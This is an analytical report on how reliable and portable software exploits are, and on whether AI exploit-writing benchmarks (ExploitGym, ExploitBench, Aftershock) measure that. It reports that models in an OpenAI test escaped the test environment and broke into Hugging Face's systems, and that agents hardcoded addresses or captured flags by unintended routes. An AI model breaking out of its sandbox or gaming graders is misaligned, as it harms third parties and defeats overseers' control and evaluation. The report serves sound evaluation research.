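Microsoft announced its Exploitability Index in August 2008 to predict whether attackers would get working exploit code for a vulnerability or only "inconsistent exploit code" that wouldn't work every time (Microsoft, 2008). Roger's *Announcing the Exploitability Index* gives the original three ratings: consistent exploit code likely, inconsistent exploit code likely, and functioning exploit code unlikely. Customers with many updates to install could put off those for vulnerabilities with the second rating, since unreliable exploitation makes a vulnerability "a less attractive target for attackers". Roger adds that attackers may get more consistent results if they better understand and control the target's environment.

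The index now has four ratings, which make reliability harder to judge. Microsoft rates a flaw "exploitation more likely" if attackers could exploit it consistently and have exploited flaws of that type before. "Exploitation less likely" covers flaws that would give an attacker varied results, but also flaws that need expertise or precise timing, so readers can't tell whether Microsoft expects an exploit that often fails or one that is hard to write but then works well. The other two ratings are for flaws that attackers are already exploiting and flaws they are unlikely to exploit at all.

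Microsoft's ratings also omit differences between Windows versions. When a flaw affects several versions, Microsoft publishes the highest rating among them. This is sensible for a customer with a mixture of machines, but a flaw that is easy to exploit on Windows 7 and hard to exploit on Windows 10 gets the same rating as one that is easy to exploit on both.

Such forecasts are difficult to check. Microsoft's *One Month Analysis* reviewed the company's first set of ratings and noted that no working exploit code had appeared in public for five of the flaws with the top rating. "We actually feel pretty good about this", the review continues, because some customers had feared that the ratings would encourage people to write exploits. The lack of public exploits is a fair answer to those customers, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts were right, because a reliable exploit may have been possible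 even if nobody published one.

### The standards compared

| Standard | What it asks for | What a crash means | Tests more than one version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| kernelCTF bonus | Success in 90% of runs | A failed run | No |
| kernelCTF hardened target (older rules) | Success in 70% of runs | A failed run | No |
| v8CTF | Success in 80% of runs, average run under five minutes | A failed run | No |
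| Pwn2Own | One success in three attempts, with changes allowed in between | Usually one lost attempt | No |
| Zerodium's iOS 9 offer | "Reliable" operation, with no figure | Not specified | Required several device models; testing not public |
| Metasploit ranks | No crashes at the top, version handling in the middle, success rates at the bottom | Rules out the top rank | No, but rewards exploits that detect the version |
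| Metasploit labels | A description of repeatability, with no figure | Has its own set of labels | No |
| Microsoft's index | A forecast of whether attackers could exploit the flaw consistently | Not rated separately | No, one rating covers all versions |

Only the two Google programs measure an exploit's reliability directly. None of the public tests runs the same exploit against a range of versions and reports how its success rate changes, so they don't show whether an exploit that succeeds 90% of the time on one kernel would work on last month's kernel.

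### Blaster and WannaCry

Real attackers have often fallen far short of these thresholds and still done a great deal of harm. The Blaster worm, which spread between Windows computers in August 2003, needed a different memory address for Windows XP than for Windows 2000, but it didn't check which one it was attacking. According to Symantec's analysis, it used the XP version of the attack about 80% of the time and the Windows 2000 version otherwise.

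A wrong guess crashed the Windows service the worm was attacking. Windows XP depends on that service, so it displayed a one-minute countdown and restarted. This was how many owners learned that something was wrong with their computer. But the restart brought the vulnerable service back, and the next infected machine that found the computer could attack it again. Microsoft later estimated that the worm had infected at least 8 million computers.

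Guessing was good enough for Blaster because the worm made a huge number of attempts and its creators didn't care which computers it infected. For a spy who wants to get into one particular computer unnoticed, even a 20% chance of a crash may be too high.

WannaCry, which spread around the world in May 2017, encrypted people's files and demanded payment to restore them. It moved between computers using EternalBlue, the exploit that had once crashed many of the NSA's own targets. About 98% of the infected computers that Kaspersky counted ran Windows 7, though early news coverage blamed the damage on old computers running Windows XP. XP was vulnerable, but WannaCry's version of the exploit didn't work on it. When the security company Kryptos Logic attacked test machines running XP, they crashed with a blue screen instead of becoming infected.

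Poor portability does little to limit an exploit's damage when most people use the version it works on. The exploit WannaCry used did not work on Windows 10, so the attack depended mostly on one family of Windows versions. It still disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service's hospital and other trusts in England, according to the National Audit Office, and led to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7 without the update that Microsoft had released two months before.

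The XP machines also show that a failed exploit can still do harm. A hospital can't use a computer that keeps crashing, even if no one has encrypted its files.

### BlueKeep

In May 2019 Microsoft fixed BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows service that lets people control a computer remotely. Because a worm could have used the flaw, security researchers watched closely for attacks. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, had set up honeypots in several countries. These decoy computers, left open to attack, began to crash and restart in late October. Beaumont shared the crash data with Marcus Hutchins, who found traces of a BlueKeep exploit in it. The attackers were trying to install software that mines cryptocurrency.

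The attackers had probably taken their exploit from Metasploit, which had published a BlueKeep module in September. Metasploit ranked the module "manual" because users had to specify the target's setup by hand, and a wrong choice would crash the machine. Users could hardly have anticipated that the module also didn't work on computers with Microsoft's defence against Meltdown, an unrelated processor flaw. It would crash a vulnerable computer whose owner had installed that earlier update but not the one for BlueKeep. The module's developers fixed this after the crashes became public.

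Microsoft saw the same thing on a larger scale. Crashes of the remote-control service rose from about 10 to about 100 a day starting on 6 September, when the Metasploit module came out. Microsoft's researchers used these crash reports to trace the attacks. In 2008, a crash report had similarly led their colleagues to an unknown Windows flaw.

Cases like this one came to light because the exploits caused crashes, so the public record probably overrepresents unreliable exploits. If another group had a BlueKeep exploit that never crashed anything, Beaumont's honeypots might have recorded little that looked unusual.

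### Carrying an exploit for each version

Blaster guessed which version of Windows its target ran, but better-resourced attackers identify the version first and choose an exploit to match. In March 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna that contained 23 exploits, combined into five complete chains. Each chain could give an attacker full control of a phone when its user visited a web page. Together, the chains covered iOS versions from 13.0 (released in September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023).

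When someone opened a web page that carried the kit, a script checked that the visitor was using a real iPhone, then identified the model and iOS version before loading the exploit for that combination. It stopped if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, a setting with stronger defences, or if the owner was browsing privately. Stopping loses the attacker one victim, but running an exploit that doesn't fit the phone may cause a crash. That could lead investigators to the exploit, and Apple could then release a fix for every iPhone.

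Google traced the kit first to a customer of a surveillance company, then to a group it suspects of spying for Russia, which used it against Ukrainians, and later to a group in China that used it to make money. Each could attack phones running four years' worth of iOS versions, even though no single exploit in the kit had to work on every version. Testing one exploit on every version would correctly show that its portability was limited, but would greatly underestimate what the owner of the whole kit could do.

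## Do tests of AI exploit writing measure reliability?

The two main tests of AI exploit writing, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, do not report how often a finished exploit works. ExploitGym gives an agent credit for a single break-in. ExploitBench requires three successes in a row, which rules out the most fragile exploits, but it also lets the agent resubmit a failed exploit. Both tests came out in May 2026, and AI companies now use them to describe what their new models can do.

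### Earlier and simpler tests

CyberGym, released in 2025, contains 1,507 tasks based on old flaws in 188 large software projects, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). The agent gets a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and must write an input that makes the program crash. Such an input is only a proof of concept, so CyberGym doesn't measure how well a model's exploits work.

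CVE-Bench requires real attacks on 40 flaws in web applications. Lee and Brumley write that the best agents in the original study succeeded on up to 13% of the tasks. If a web flaw doesn't depend on memory layout, one success is fairly good evidence that the attack will work again on the same version of the application, but weak evidence that it will work on other versions.

Anthropic tests whether models can exploit smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version of the test with 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed. Each model got eight attempts at each contract, and its score was the money it stole in simulation, counting only the best attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, a non-public model, scored $35 million. The total depends heavily on how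 much money each contract held, and the best of eight attempts doesn't show how many failed.

### ExploitGym: one flag within two hours

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 520 come from ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. For each task, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Testers normally withhold the fix. The agent has two hours to turn the input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code.

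The agent attacks a separate target that contains a flag, a randomly generated secret that the agent can read only by breaking in. It can attack any number of times and can ask a control server to restore the target to a clean state. If the agent submits the right flag, an AI judge reads its work to check that it used the intended flaw.

Many agents captured flags without using the intended flaw. Mythos Preview used the intended flaw for 157 of its 226 flags, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for 120 of its 210. To check the judging, two of the researchers reviewed a sample of these successes by hand. One of the AI judges agreed with them in all 58 cases that the researchers could decide.

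A captured flag is strong evidence that the agent broke in, because the flag is a secret the agent can't know in advance. But the testers don't run the exploit again to see whether it still works. An exploit that works in 5% of runs has a 90% chance of capturing the flag within 45 independent tries. If it does, it gets the same credit as an exploit that never fails. After a crash, the agent loses only the time it takes to reset the target.

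Some agents succeeded by repeated guessing. *ExploitGym* first ran every task with defences such as address randomisation turned off, which removes much of the variation between runs, and then repeated the successful tasks with the standard defences on. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. One method that agents used against address randomisation was to keep guessing the unknown part of an address until they got it right, though any single guess would probably fail.

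The defences may not explain the whole drop from 157 to 45. An agent that has solved a task once may fail the next time even under the same conditions, and a single attempt per task can't show how often that happens. When the researchers combined the results of all the models, including some runs with a six-hour limit, they counted 239 tasks that at least one agent had solved.

Models can also fail on ExploitGym for reasons other than a lack of skill. Some refused to write an exploit for safety reasons, and others concluded that the flaw was impossible to exploit and gave up early. That conclusion may sometimes have been right, since the designers don't have a working exploit for every task.

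*ExploitGym* concludes that current agents are "not yet reliable across all targets". Here, "reliable" refers to how many tasks an agent can solve, not how often its exploits work.

An agent also has no reason to improve its exploit after it has captured the flag. If someone ran each winning exploit 100 times, the results might therefore underestimate the model's ability to write reliable exploits, because the task didn't require them.

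### ExploitBench: three rounds that must agree

ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, all bugs in V8, but Lee and Brumley check each success more strictly. Every task comes in a container, a packaged copy of the software and everything it needs to run. V8's usual defences are on, including address randomisation. The agent gets the fix for the bug, but no input that triggers it. It has up to 300 turns, and in each turn it thinks and then uses a tool, for example to run a command.

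When the agent wants to test an exploit, it submits a file for grading. The grading software runs the file in three rounds and changes several details between them, such as the layout of the memory and the address that the exploit has to reach. The agent earns credit for one of the 16 steps of exploitation only if the file achieves that step in all three rounds. (Lee and Brumley call these steps flags, but they have nothing to do with the secret flags in ExploitGym.)

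The three-round rule prevents a common shortcut from earning credit, that of finding an address once and writing it into the exploit as a fixed number. The instructions warn agents that this will fail, but when Lee and Brumley audited the test runs, they still found 429 submissions with hardcoded addresses, all of which were denied credit under the rule.

The rule didn't necessarily catch 429 exploits that would otherwise have passed. In Lee and Brumley's example, the address is just the digits 1 to 8 in order, which would be unlikely to work even once. The audit also covered only 615 runs, while nine models making three attempts at each of 41 bugs would produce 1,107.

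Agents can submit files for grading as often as they like, and they keep the credit for a step even if a later file fails to achieve it. Lee and Brumley allow this so that agents can develop the parts of an exploit separately. As a result, an agent's score for a task may come from several files. Code execution is the top step, and the attempt ends as soon as one file achieves it. By then the exploit has passed three rounds in a row, and the test doesn't run it again.

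Each model gets three attempts at every bug, and the headline score counts a step if any attempt achieved it. Mythos Preview's score of 18 out of 41 therefore means that it achieved code execution at least once on 18 bugs. For the median bug among those 18, it succeeded in two of the three attempts. Lee and Brumley report this measure of agent consistency separately from the headline score.

A best-of-three score can rise simply because the model gets more attempts. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 bugs, but that total includes a second set of attempts in which the testing software sent the model reminders and encouragement. Counting only the second set, it succeeded on 16.

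### How much do three successes prove?

The answer depends on how many times the agent submitted the exploit. Suppose an exploit works with probability p in each round, and the rounds are independent. It passes one grading call with probability p³, and it passes at least one of n calls with probability

1 − (1 − p³)ⁿ

An exploit that works half the time has a 12.5% chance of passing a single call. If the agent submits the same file ten times, it has about a 74% chance of passing at least once. The table gives the chances for other exploits. These figures are calculated from the rules of the test, and nobody has measured them.

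| Reliability of the exploit | Passes one call | Passes at least one of 10 | Passes at least one of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 73.7% | 98.2% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 72.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one call, the rule is so strict that an exploit meeting the 80% requirement of Google's v8CTF program would fail it almost half the time. With ten calls, most exploits that work half the time pass, and with 30 calls (ten in each of the three attempts) nearly all of them do. Most exploits that work only 20% of the time still fail.

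These figures probably overstate how often weak exploits get through. An agent can run an exploit on its own copy of V8 before submitting it, and if the exploit fails, the agent may fix it instead of submitting the same file again. The rounds also may not be fully independent, because an exploit that fails due to a wrong assumption about the build will fail in every round. Lee and Brumley have published the transcripts of the public models' attempts, so other researchers could count how often an agent earned credit by resubmitting an unchanged file.

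Even a pass on the first call leaves a lot of uncertainty about how reliable the exploit is. An exploit that works 37% of the time would pass about one call in 20, so at the usual 95% confidence level, a single pass shows only that the exploit works at least about 37% of the time.

All three rounds use the same version of V8 with the same settings, so the rule can't show whether an exploit works on any other version. Lee and Brumley acknowledge this limit. They distinguish reliability from weaponisation, which means turning an exploit into something an attacker can use, for instance by hiding it from security software. They write that the two "are real concerns for deployed risk and both are out of scope here."

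Elsewhere, the paper says the three-round rule means the exploits "should be reliable". This is compatible with the first statement, which uses a broader definition of reliability that includes portability, or whether an exploit works when the attacker isn't sure which build the target runs. The second statement is only about the build in the test, and even for that build it is convincing only for exploits that passed within a few calls.

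### Why designers use a single fixed target

A fixed target makes the results repeatable. Most programs depend on other software that changes over time, so an exploit that works in a test environment today may fail after someone rebuilds that environment next year. To prevent this, Lee and Brumley fixed the versions of the operating system, the installed packages and all the components of V8. A researcher testing a new model in two years can give it the same tasks that Mythos Preview had.

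Pinning the target to one build also makes failures easier to interpret, because the designers can check in advance that the bug is there and every model faces the same obstacles.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym have been useful for comparing models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many older cybersecurity tests, which made them look similar. The two newer tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits.

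A fixed target also makes automatic grading simpler. ExploitBench needs no human or AI judge, and the same file gets the same result if the random settings are the same. Lee and Brumley point out that developers increasingly use such tests to train models as well as evaluate them. If luck affected the grades, a model would sometimes be rewarded for a bad exploit or go unrewarded for a good one, and would learn more slowly.

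Repeated attempts are also expensive. Mythos Preview's attempts at ExploitBench tasks cost an average of $204 each, so three attempts at all 41 bugs cost about $25,000. A single attempt by GPT-5.5 at every ExploitGym task cost about $31,000, so measuring its consistency properly, with ten attempts per task, would cost over $300,000.

Rerunning a finished exploit costs much less than repeating the agent's attempt, because it doesn't use the model. One grading call on ExploitBench starts V8 twelve times and takes a few seconds at most, so a hundred runs would probably take about a minute. Kernel exploits would take longer, since the whole virtual machine has to restart after a crash, but rerunning them would still cost little compared with writing them. Even when repeating the agent's attempts many times costs too much, a benchmark can still afford to rerun each finished exploit.

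Testing on other versions is somewhere in between. Someone has to build each version and confirm that it contains the bug, and ExploitBench's containers already take up about 80 GB each.

Containers also help keep attacks inside the test, though attacks can still escape. In July 2026, OpenAI ran models on ExploitGym with limited internet access and without the models' usual safeguards. According to Decipher, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to the test environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A more realistic test, with more machines and more connections between them, might be harder to contain.

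For some purposes, a single success is enough. If a software company is deciding which of its bugs to fix first, a working exploit for one of them matters even if the exploit often fails. Lee and Brumley suggest using their test this way. They also say they report the best of three attempts because they want to know the most a model can do, which is a sensible choice for that purpose.

### The scores that companies report

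Scores on both tests have risen quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Four months earlier, the best public model had achieved code execution on just one bug. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. In May, Mythos Preview had succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17.5%, although the two models may have had different time limits or settings.

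OpenAI also tested Astra on a new version of ExploitBench, with bugs from the previous three months, because the original had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. The model scored only 39.0% on the new version, according to noze. The score may be lower because people have published explanations of how to exploit many of the older bugs. The three-round rule stops a model from copying an old exploit with its addresses, but the model can still reuse a technique from its training data. The newer bugs may also be harder to exploit. Either way, the gap is in how many bugs the model can exploit, and the exploits it does write could be equally reliable on both versions.

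Astra's perfect score on the original test doesn't establish how reliable its exploits are, and what the score means depends on how OpenAI calculated it. Epoch AI explains that ExploitBench's public leaderboard gives the average share of the 16 steps that a model achieves across its attempts. A 100% average would mean that Astra succeeded in every attempt, so its agent consistency on these bugs would be perfect. Under the best-of-three method, Astra would need to succeed only once on each bug.

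The number of grading calls would be a better measure of reliability than either score. Suppose Astra made three attempts at each of the 41 bugs, and all 123 exploits passed the first time it submitted them. At three rounds per submission, that would be 369 rounds without a failure, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the exploits work on average at least 99% of the time on the builds in the test. But if Astra typically had to submit the same file eight times before it passed, the exploits would work only about half the time, and the score would still be 100%.

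Anthropic uses the same tests in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of new models. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists five cybersecurity tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and concludes that the model is far behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. In a later card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 does much better than Opus 5 on almost all its cybersecurity tests. These comparisons are good evidence that one model can exploit more bugs than another, but they don't show which model's exploits work more often.

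Anthropic upgraded the model again in November 2026. *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 in an internal test called CVE Rediscovery. That test measures skill at finding flaws, which is separate from skill at exploiting them.

Researchers at these companies know that reliability matters. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say stability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell because an attacker may get only one attempt. They also describe a nearly deterministic exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for a bug whose public exploits depended on luck. But this is a single example that the researchers chose, and a model's score doesn't depend on how stable its exploits are once they pass.

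OpenAI's safety policy doesn't require a particular success rate either. Under the policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop "functional" exploits for them without human help. It can also reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

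"Functional" is a reasonable standard for decisions about safeguards. Once a model can write an exploit that works some of the time, the company has good reason to restrict access before knowing whether the exploit works in 50% or 90% of runs. But estimating how many computers an attacker could break into with that exploit requires knowing its success rate and the versions it works on, and a score on ExploitBench or ExploitGym provides neither.

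## How reliable and portable are the exploits that AI agents write?

The most direct evidence comes from Aftershock, a study by Shehada and Qian of Android exploits written by an AI agent. The median exploit succeeded 90% of the time, which would meet the requirement for kernelCTF's reliability bonus, and the agent adapted every exploit to other versions of the Android kernel. But all 17 exploits had already passed a test, and the agent could study each new kernel before attacking it. The results therefore don't show how often an unchanged exploit would work on a phone whose software version the attacker doesn't know.

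### From 10,301 vulnerabilities to 17 exploits

Shehada and Qian started with 10,301 publicly known Linux kernel vulnerabilities. Automatic filters and AI reviews cut the list to 152 that seemed to affect Android and to be reachable from an ordinary app. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, then tried to trigger each of these bugs on a virtual Android phone and succeeded with 38.

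For each of the 38, the agent got one attempt, with a spending limit, to write an exploit that takes full control of the phone. It had the fix, the kernel's source code and a virtual phone that it could inspect with administrator rights. It couldn't search the web for published exploits, and the researchers gave it no advice on technique. The finished exploit had to start as an ordinary app, with Android's usual defences turned on.

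When an exploit seemed ready, the agent submitted the app to an automatic evaluator. The evaluator started a second virtual phone with the same kernel, put a new secret in a protected file and ran the app. The agent had no direct access to this phone and received only a pass or fail result, with a rough reason for any failure. It could then revise the app and resubmit it. A separate AI reviewer checked that each successful exploit used the intended bug.

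ExploitGym is more lenient than Aftershock, because its agents attack the graded target directly and can have it reset. In Aftershock, an exploit would have failed if it depended on something the agent had set up on its own phone. Still, a pass in Aftershock meant only that some version of the exploit had worked once. The agent passed on 17 of the 38 bugs.

### Ten runs for each exploit

Shehada and Qian then ran each exploit on ten newly started virtual phones. A run counted as a success only if the exploit took control and read the secret without crashing the kernel. If an exploit succeeded in fewer than eight runs, the agent had to try to improve it. The final scores were:

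| Successful runs out of ten | Number of exploits |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

Altogether, 143 of the 170 runs succeeded, or 84%. The published human-written exploits that Zeng and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 79.7% on an idle system and 54.3% on a busy one. This suggests that the AI-written exploits aren't unusually fragile, but it can't show whether agents or people write more reliable exploits, because the human-written ones attacked different bugs on a different kernel.

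The agent reworked the five exploits that had succeeded in fewer than eight of ten runs. Three of them then reached at least eight, including one that went from four successes to ten. This raised the number of exploits with a success rate of at least 80% from 12 of 17 to 15, but the median stayed at 90%.

The table also leaves out two exploits that probably would have scored badly. In both cases the agent took control of its own virtual phone, then used up its budget trying to make the exploit work on fresh ones. If both had failed all ten runs, the overall success rate would have dropped from 84% to 75%, 15 of the 19 exploits would have reached 80%, and the median would again have stayed at 90%.

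One of the two missing exploits was for Bad Epoll, the flaw behind the kernelCTF exploit that reportedly works about 99% of the time on a Linux server. The agent had the harder job of attacking from inside an Android app. Its exploit damaged the kernel in a way that blocked later steps, and the agent ran out of money before it could read the secret.

Ten runs are enough to tell a strong exploit from a very weak one, but too few to measure any single exploit's reliability precisely. An exploit that succeeds in all ten runs could still have a true success rate of about 72%. The rule for reworking exploits also slightly inflates the results. An exploit with a true success rate of 70% has a 38% chance of succeeding in eight or more runs, in which case it keeps a score above its true rate. If it scores lower, the agent gets a chance to improve it.

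Every run began on a freshly started phone, and the researchers didn't vary how busy it was. A phone that someone has been using for a week, with dozens of apps open, might be harder to exploit. The published exploits in Zeng and colleagues' tests succeeded about a third less often, on average, when the system was busy.

### Races and retries

Shehada and Qian attribute most of the variation between exploits to whether an exploit has to win a race and whether it can safely retry after a miss. The seven exploits with perfect scores either depend little on chance or check the state of memory before doing anything dangerous. The two weak ones depend on delicate timing. Background network activity in the kernel disrupts one. The other has to hit a window of less than a millionth of a second, and the kernel sometimes rearranges the memory the exploit has prepared.

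This explanation fits the 99% figure for Bad Epoll, since that exploit has to win a very narrow race but can lose it without crashing anything. It also makes sense of why spending more money didn't always help. The agent spent about half its improvement budget on a single exploit, which still succeeded in only three runs out of ten.

But the evidence for this explanation is weak. Shehada and Qian developed it by studying exploits whose scores they already knew, and only two of the 17 had low scores. Protections against failure don't explain the difference in scores, because nearly all the exploits had some. Every exploit checked whether its earlier steps had worked before continuing. The weakest one failed nine times out of ten, even though it could detect that it had won its race.

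The published scores also don't separate failures that crashed the phone from failures that left it running, so they don't show which of these exploits an attacker could safely retry.

### Other kernels and real phones

Shehada and Qian next had the agent adapt each exploit twice. One target was the newest vulnerable kernel on the same branch, and the other was a kernel from a neighbouring branch, such as Linux 5.15 or 6.6 for an exploit written for 6.1. The agent kept all its earlier work and got the source code of the new kernel and a virtual phone that ran it. All 34 adaptations passed the blind evaluator, at a median cost of about $12 within a branch and $33 between branches. (For one exploit the two targets turned out to be the same kernel, so the agent really made 33 different moves.)

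Some of these adaptations took little more than updating addresses, but for about seven of the exploits, the agent had to rebuild a substantial part for at least one new kernel. In one case, the older kernel lacked a feature that the exploit relied on, and the agent assembled a substitute from other parts of the system. Jiang and colleagues' automatic tool couldn't do this, and it failed in all 23 cases where an exploit's original strategy was impossible on the new kernel. An agent can look for another strategy, so a difference between kernels that stops such a tool may only mean more work for the agent.

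The agent succeeded in all 34 adaptations, which is strong evidence that it can port its own exploits to nearby kernels when it has the source code and a machine to practise on. It is much weaker evidence that the exploits themselves are portable. In their notes, Shehada and Qian mention only three cases in which the exploit's code needed no changes. Three in 34 isn't a proper portability rate, though, because the agent's task was to produce a working exploit for the new kernel, and it may have changed code that would have worked as it was.

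Each adapted exploit also had to pass only once and was never scored over ten runs, so these tests don't show how reliable it was. The weakest exploit succeeded in one run out of ten on its original target, yet adapted versions of it passed on both new kernels and on two real phones. If each version had worked 10% of the time and had only one chance, the probability of all four passing would have been one in 10,000. Either the agent made the new versions far more reliable, or some of them needed several submissions.

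For the tests on real phones, the researchers used only nine of the exploits, because someone had to reinstall old software on the phones by hand. The agent tried to adapt these exploits to the Pixel 10 and to the Pixel 9 with two versions of Android. It succeeded in 12 of 14 combinations of exploit, phone and Android version. Shehada and Qian call these combinations "trials", but each one covers a whole adaptation, so the 12 out of 14 is the agent's success rate at adapting exploits and can't be compared with the 143 successful runs out of 170.

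Both failures involved the same exploit, which had worked in all ten runs on the virtual phone and which the agent had adapted to the Pixel 10. It failed on the Pixel 9 under both versions of Android because of differences in timing and in how the kernel allocates processor time. Another exploit worked on a real phone even though it had worked in only one of ten runs on the virtual one. With only nine exploits, eight of which had worked in at least nine of ten virtual runs, the data can't show how closely reliability on the virtual phone is related to success on a real one.

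An exploit can even fail when only the way it is launched changes. For another bug, the agent wrote a program that took full control of the virtual phone when launched from a developer's command line. When the agent packaged the attack as an app for the same phone and kernel, the program's memory was arranged differently and the exploit failed.

An attacker who can prepare in advance could avoid these problems. If they know which kernel builds are common, they could have an agent adapt an exploit to each one, then pick the right version for each victim, as the Coruna kit did with iPhones. They would still need a way to identify the victim's build.

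### What Anthropic's tests add

Attackers don't always have the source code. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave several Claude models 21 recent security fixes for the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the models had to work from the compiled programs. With three attempts at each bug, Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, and none of the other models produced any.

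After an exploit worked on the machine where the model developed it, Xiao and colleagues recompiled it and ran it on a fresh virtual machine, and an AI grader then ran it again. This rules out exploits that work only on a machine the model has prepared. But two successful runs can't distinguish an exploit that works 95% of the time from one that works 60%, since the weaker one would pass both runs in more than a third of cases. The fresh machine also ran the same version of Windows as the first, so the test didn't cover portability.

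Cheng and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview had written a "near-deterministic" exploit, meaning one that works almost every time, for a single V8 bug, CVE-2023-6702. This is the best-known claim about the stability of an AI-written exploit. They described the publicly known exploits for the bug as "probabilistic and uncontrolled". Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote ExploitBench, had once discussed the same plan of attack with the author of an earlier exploit, but they rejected it as too complex. Lee said the model carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly", with no public information about the technique to draw on.

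Lee's account is impressive because the model reached the same goal as an existing exploit by a different route, one that specialists had considered and given up on. If agents can often do this, the reliability of the best public exploit for a bug is a poor guide to what an attacker with an agent could achieve.

But the human-written exploit was probably quite reliable too. KAIST Hacking Lab's *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* describes an exploit for this bug that was the second valid entry in Google's v8CTF program. Slides from the same talk, by Lee and Yun (2024), list a success rate above 80% among the program's requirements. (This is Haein Lee, not the co-author of ExploitBench.) If Google applied that rule to the entry, Mythos Preview's exploit can't have raised the success rate by more than about 20 percentage points. An increase from 80% to nearly 100% would still matter to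 an attacker who gets only one try.

Cheng and colleagues don't give a success rate or a number of runs for either exploit, so readers can't tell how close "near-deterministic" is to 100%. Bugcrowd, a security company where ExploitBench's other author works, calls the exploit deterministic. The case shows that a model can write a more stable exploit than the public ones for at least one bug, but not how often models do so.

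### How consistently do agents produce exploits?

Far more researchers have rerun the agent on the same bug than have rerun the exploit it wrote. For example, Lee and Brumley report that on the ExploitBench bugs where Mythos Preview achieved code execution, it succeeded in a median of two out of three agent runs.

Their data also show that consistency falls as the task gets harder. V8 has a sandbox meant to stop a bug in the engine from exposing the rest of the program's memory. Mythos Preview gained some control inside the sandbox at least once on 35 bugs, succeeding in 99 of its 105 attempts at them (94%). It got past the sandbox at least once on 21 bugs, succeeding in 41 of 63 attempts (65%). Lee and Brumley put the typical rate for control inside the sandbox, across all the models, at 60% to 80%.

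These percentages leave out every bug on which all three attempts failed, which makes the agents look more consistent than they are. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of many bugs on any one attempt. Among the bugs it solves at least once in three attempts, its average success rate will be 57%. If the chance is 10%, the average will be 37%. Across all 41 bugs, Mythos Preview got past the sandbox in a third of its attempts.

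Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 bugs across the two sets of three attempts, but on only 13 of them in both sets. The testing software sent the model reminders in the second set, which may explain some of the difference, but the difference is still a reason not to read much into whether a model solved a particular bug in three attempts.

Xiao and colleagues ran many more attempts, though at an easier task. They gave three Claude models 18 Firefox bug fixes, and each model had 50 tries per fix to write an input that crashes the browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 tries on seven of the bugs, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. Fifty successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 94%.

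For some bugs, the result of one attempt by Mythos Preview predicts the result of the next almost perfectly, so testing each bug once is enough. For the other 11, the result of a single attempt depends at least partly on luck. These inputs were only proofs of concept. When Xiao and colleagues asked for full exploits, they went back to three attempts per bug, and Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on eight of the 18.

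The total number of working exploits a model writes doesn't show how consistently it can exploit a given bug. In an earlier Firefox test, Anthropic counted two working exploits from Opus 4.6 over several hundred attempts and 181 from Mythos Preview. This is convincing evidence of a large improvement, but the attempts covered several bugs. A model that always exploits the easy ones and never the hard ones could reach the same total as a model that exploits every bug some of the time.

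A count of bugs is even less like a success rate. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one run in 2026, an automatic system found and validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user take control of a machine. The count shows how many flaws an AI system can find, but it would be the same whether an exploit for a typical flaw worked every time or one time in ten.

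### A hundred attacks on the same server

The largest number of repeated attempts per model comes from Erdem, who had four models attack the same server 100 times each. Erdem cites a survey that found that earlier researchers had typically run each model between one and ten times. Besides the weak password and the open file server, the target had a web shop with a flaw in its database queries. The results for the three services differed widely:

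| Model | Runs that broke into all three services | Runs that broke into at least one | Most common reason for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 92 | Gave up early (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 69 | Outage at the provider (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 100 | Reached the limit of 25 steps (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 79 | Declared the job finished too soon (52 runs) |

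Claude Sonnet 4's score badly understates its consistency. The outage affected 42 of its runs, three of which still succeeded. The model broke into all three services in all of the other 58 runs. On this evidence it was probably the most consistent of the four, although it is second in the table. Anyone who repeats an agent's attempts therefore has to record why each one failed, or a problem with the provider's servers will look like a weakness of the model.

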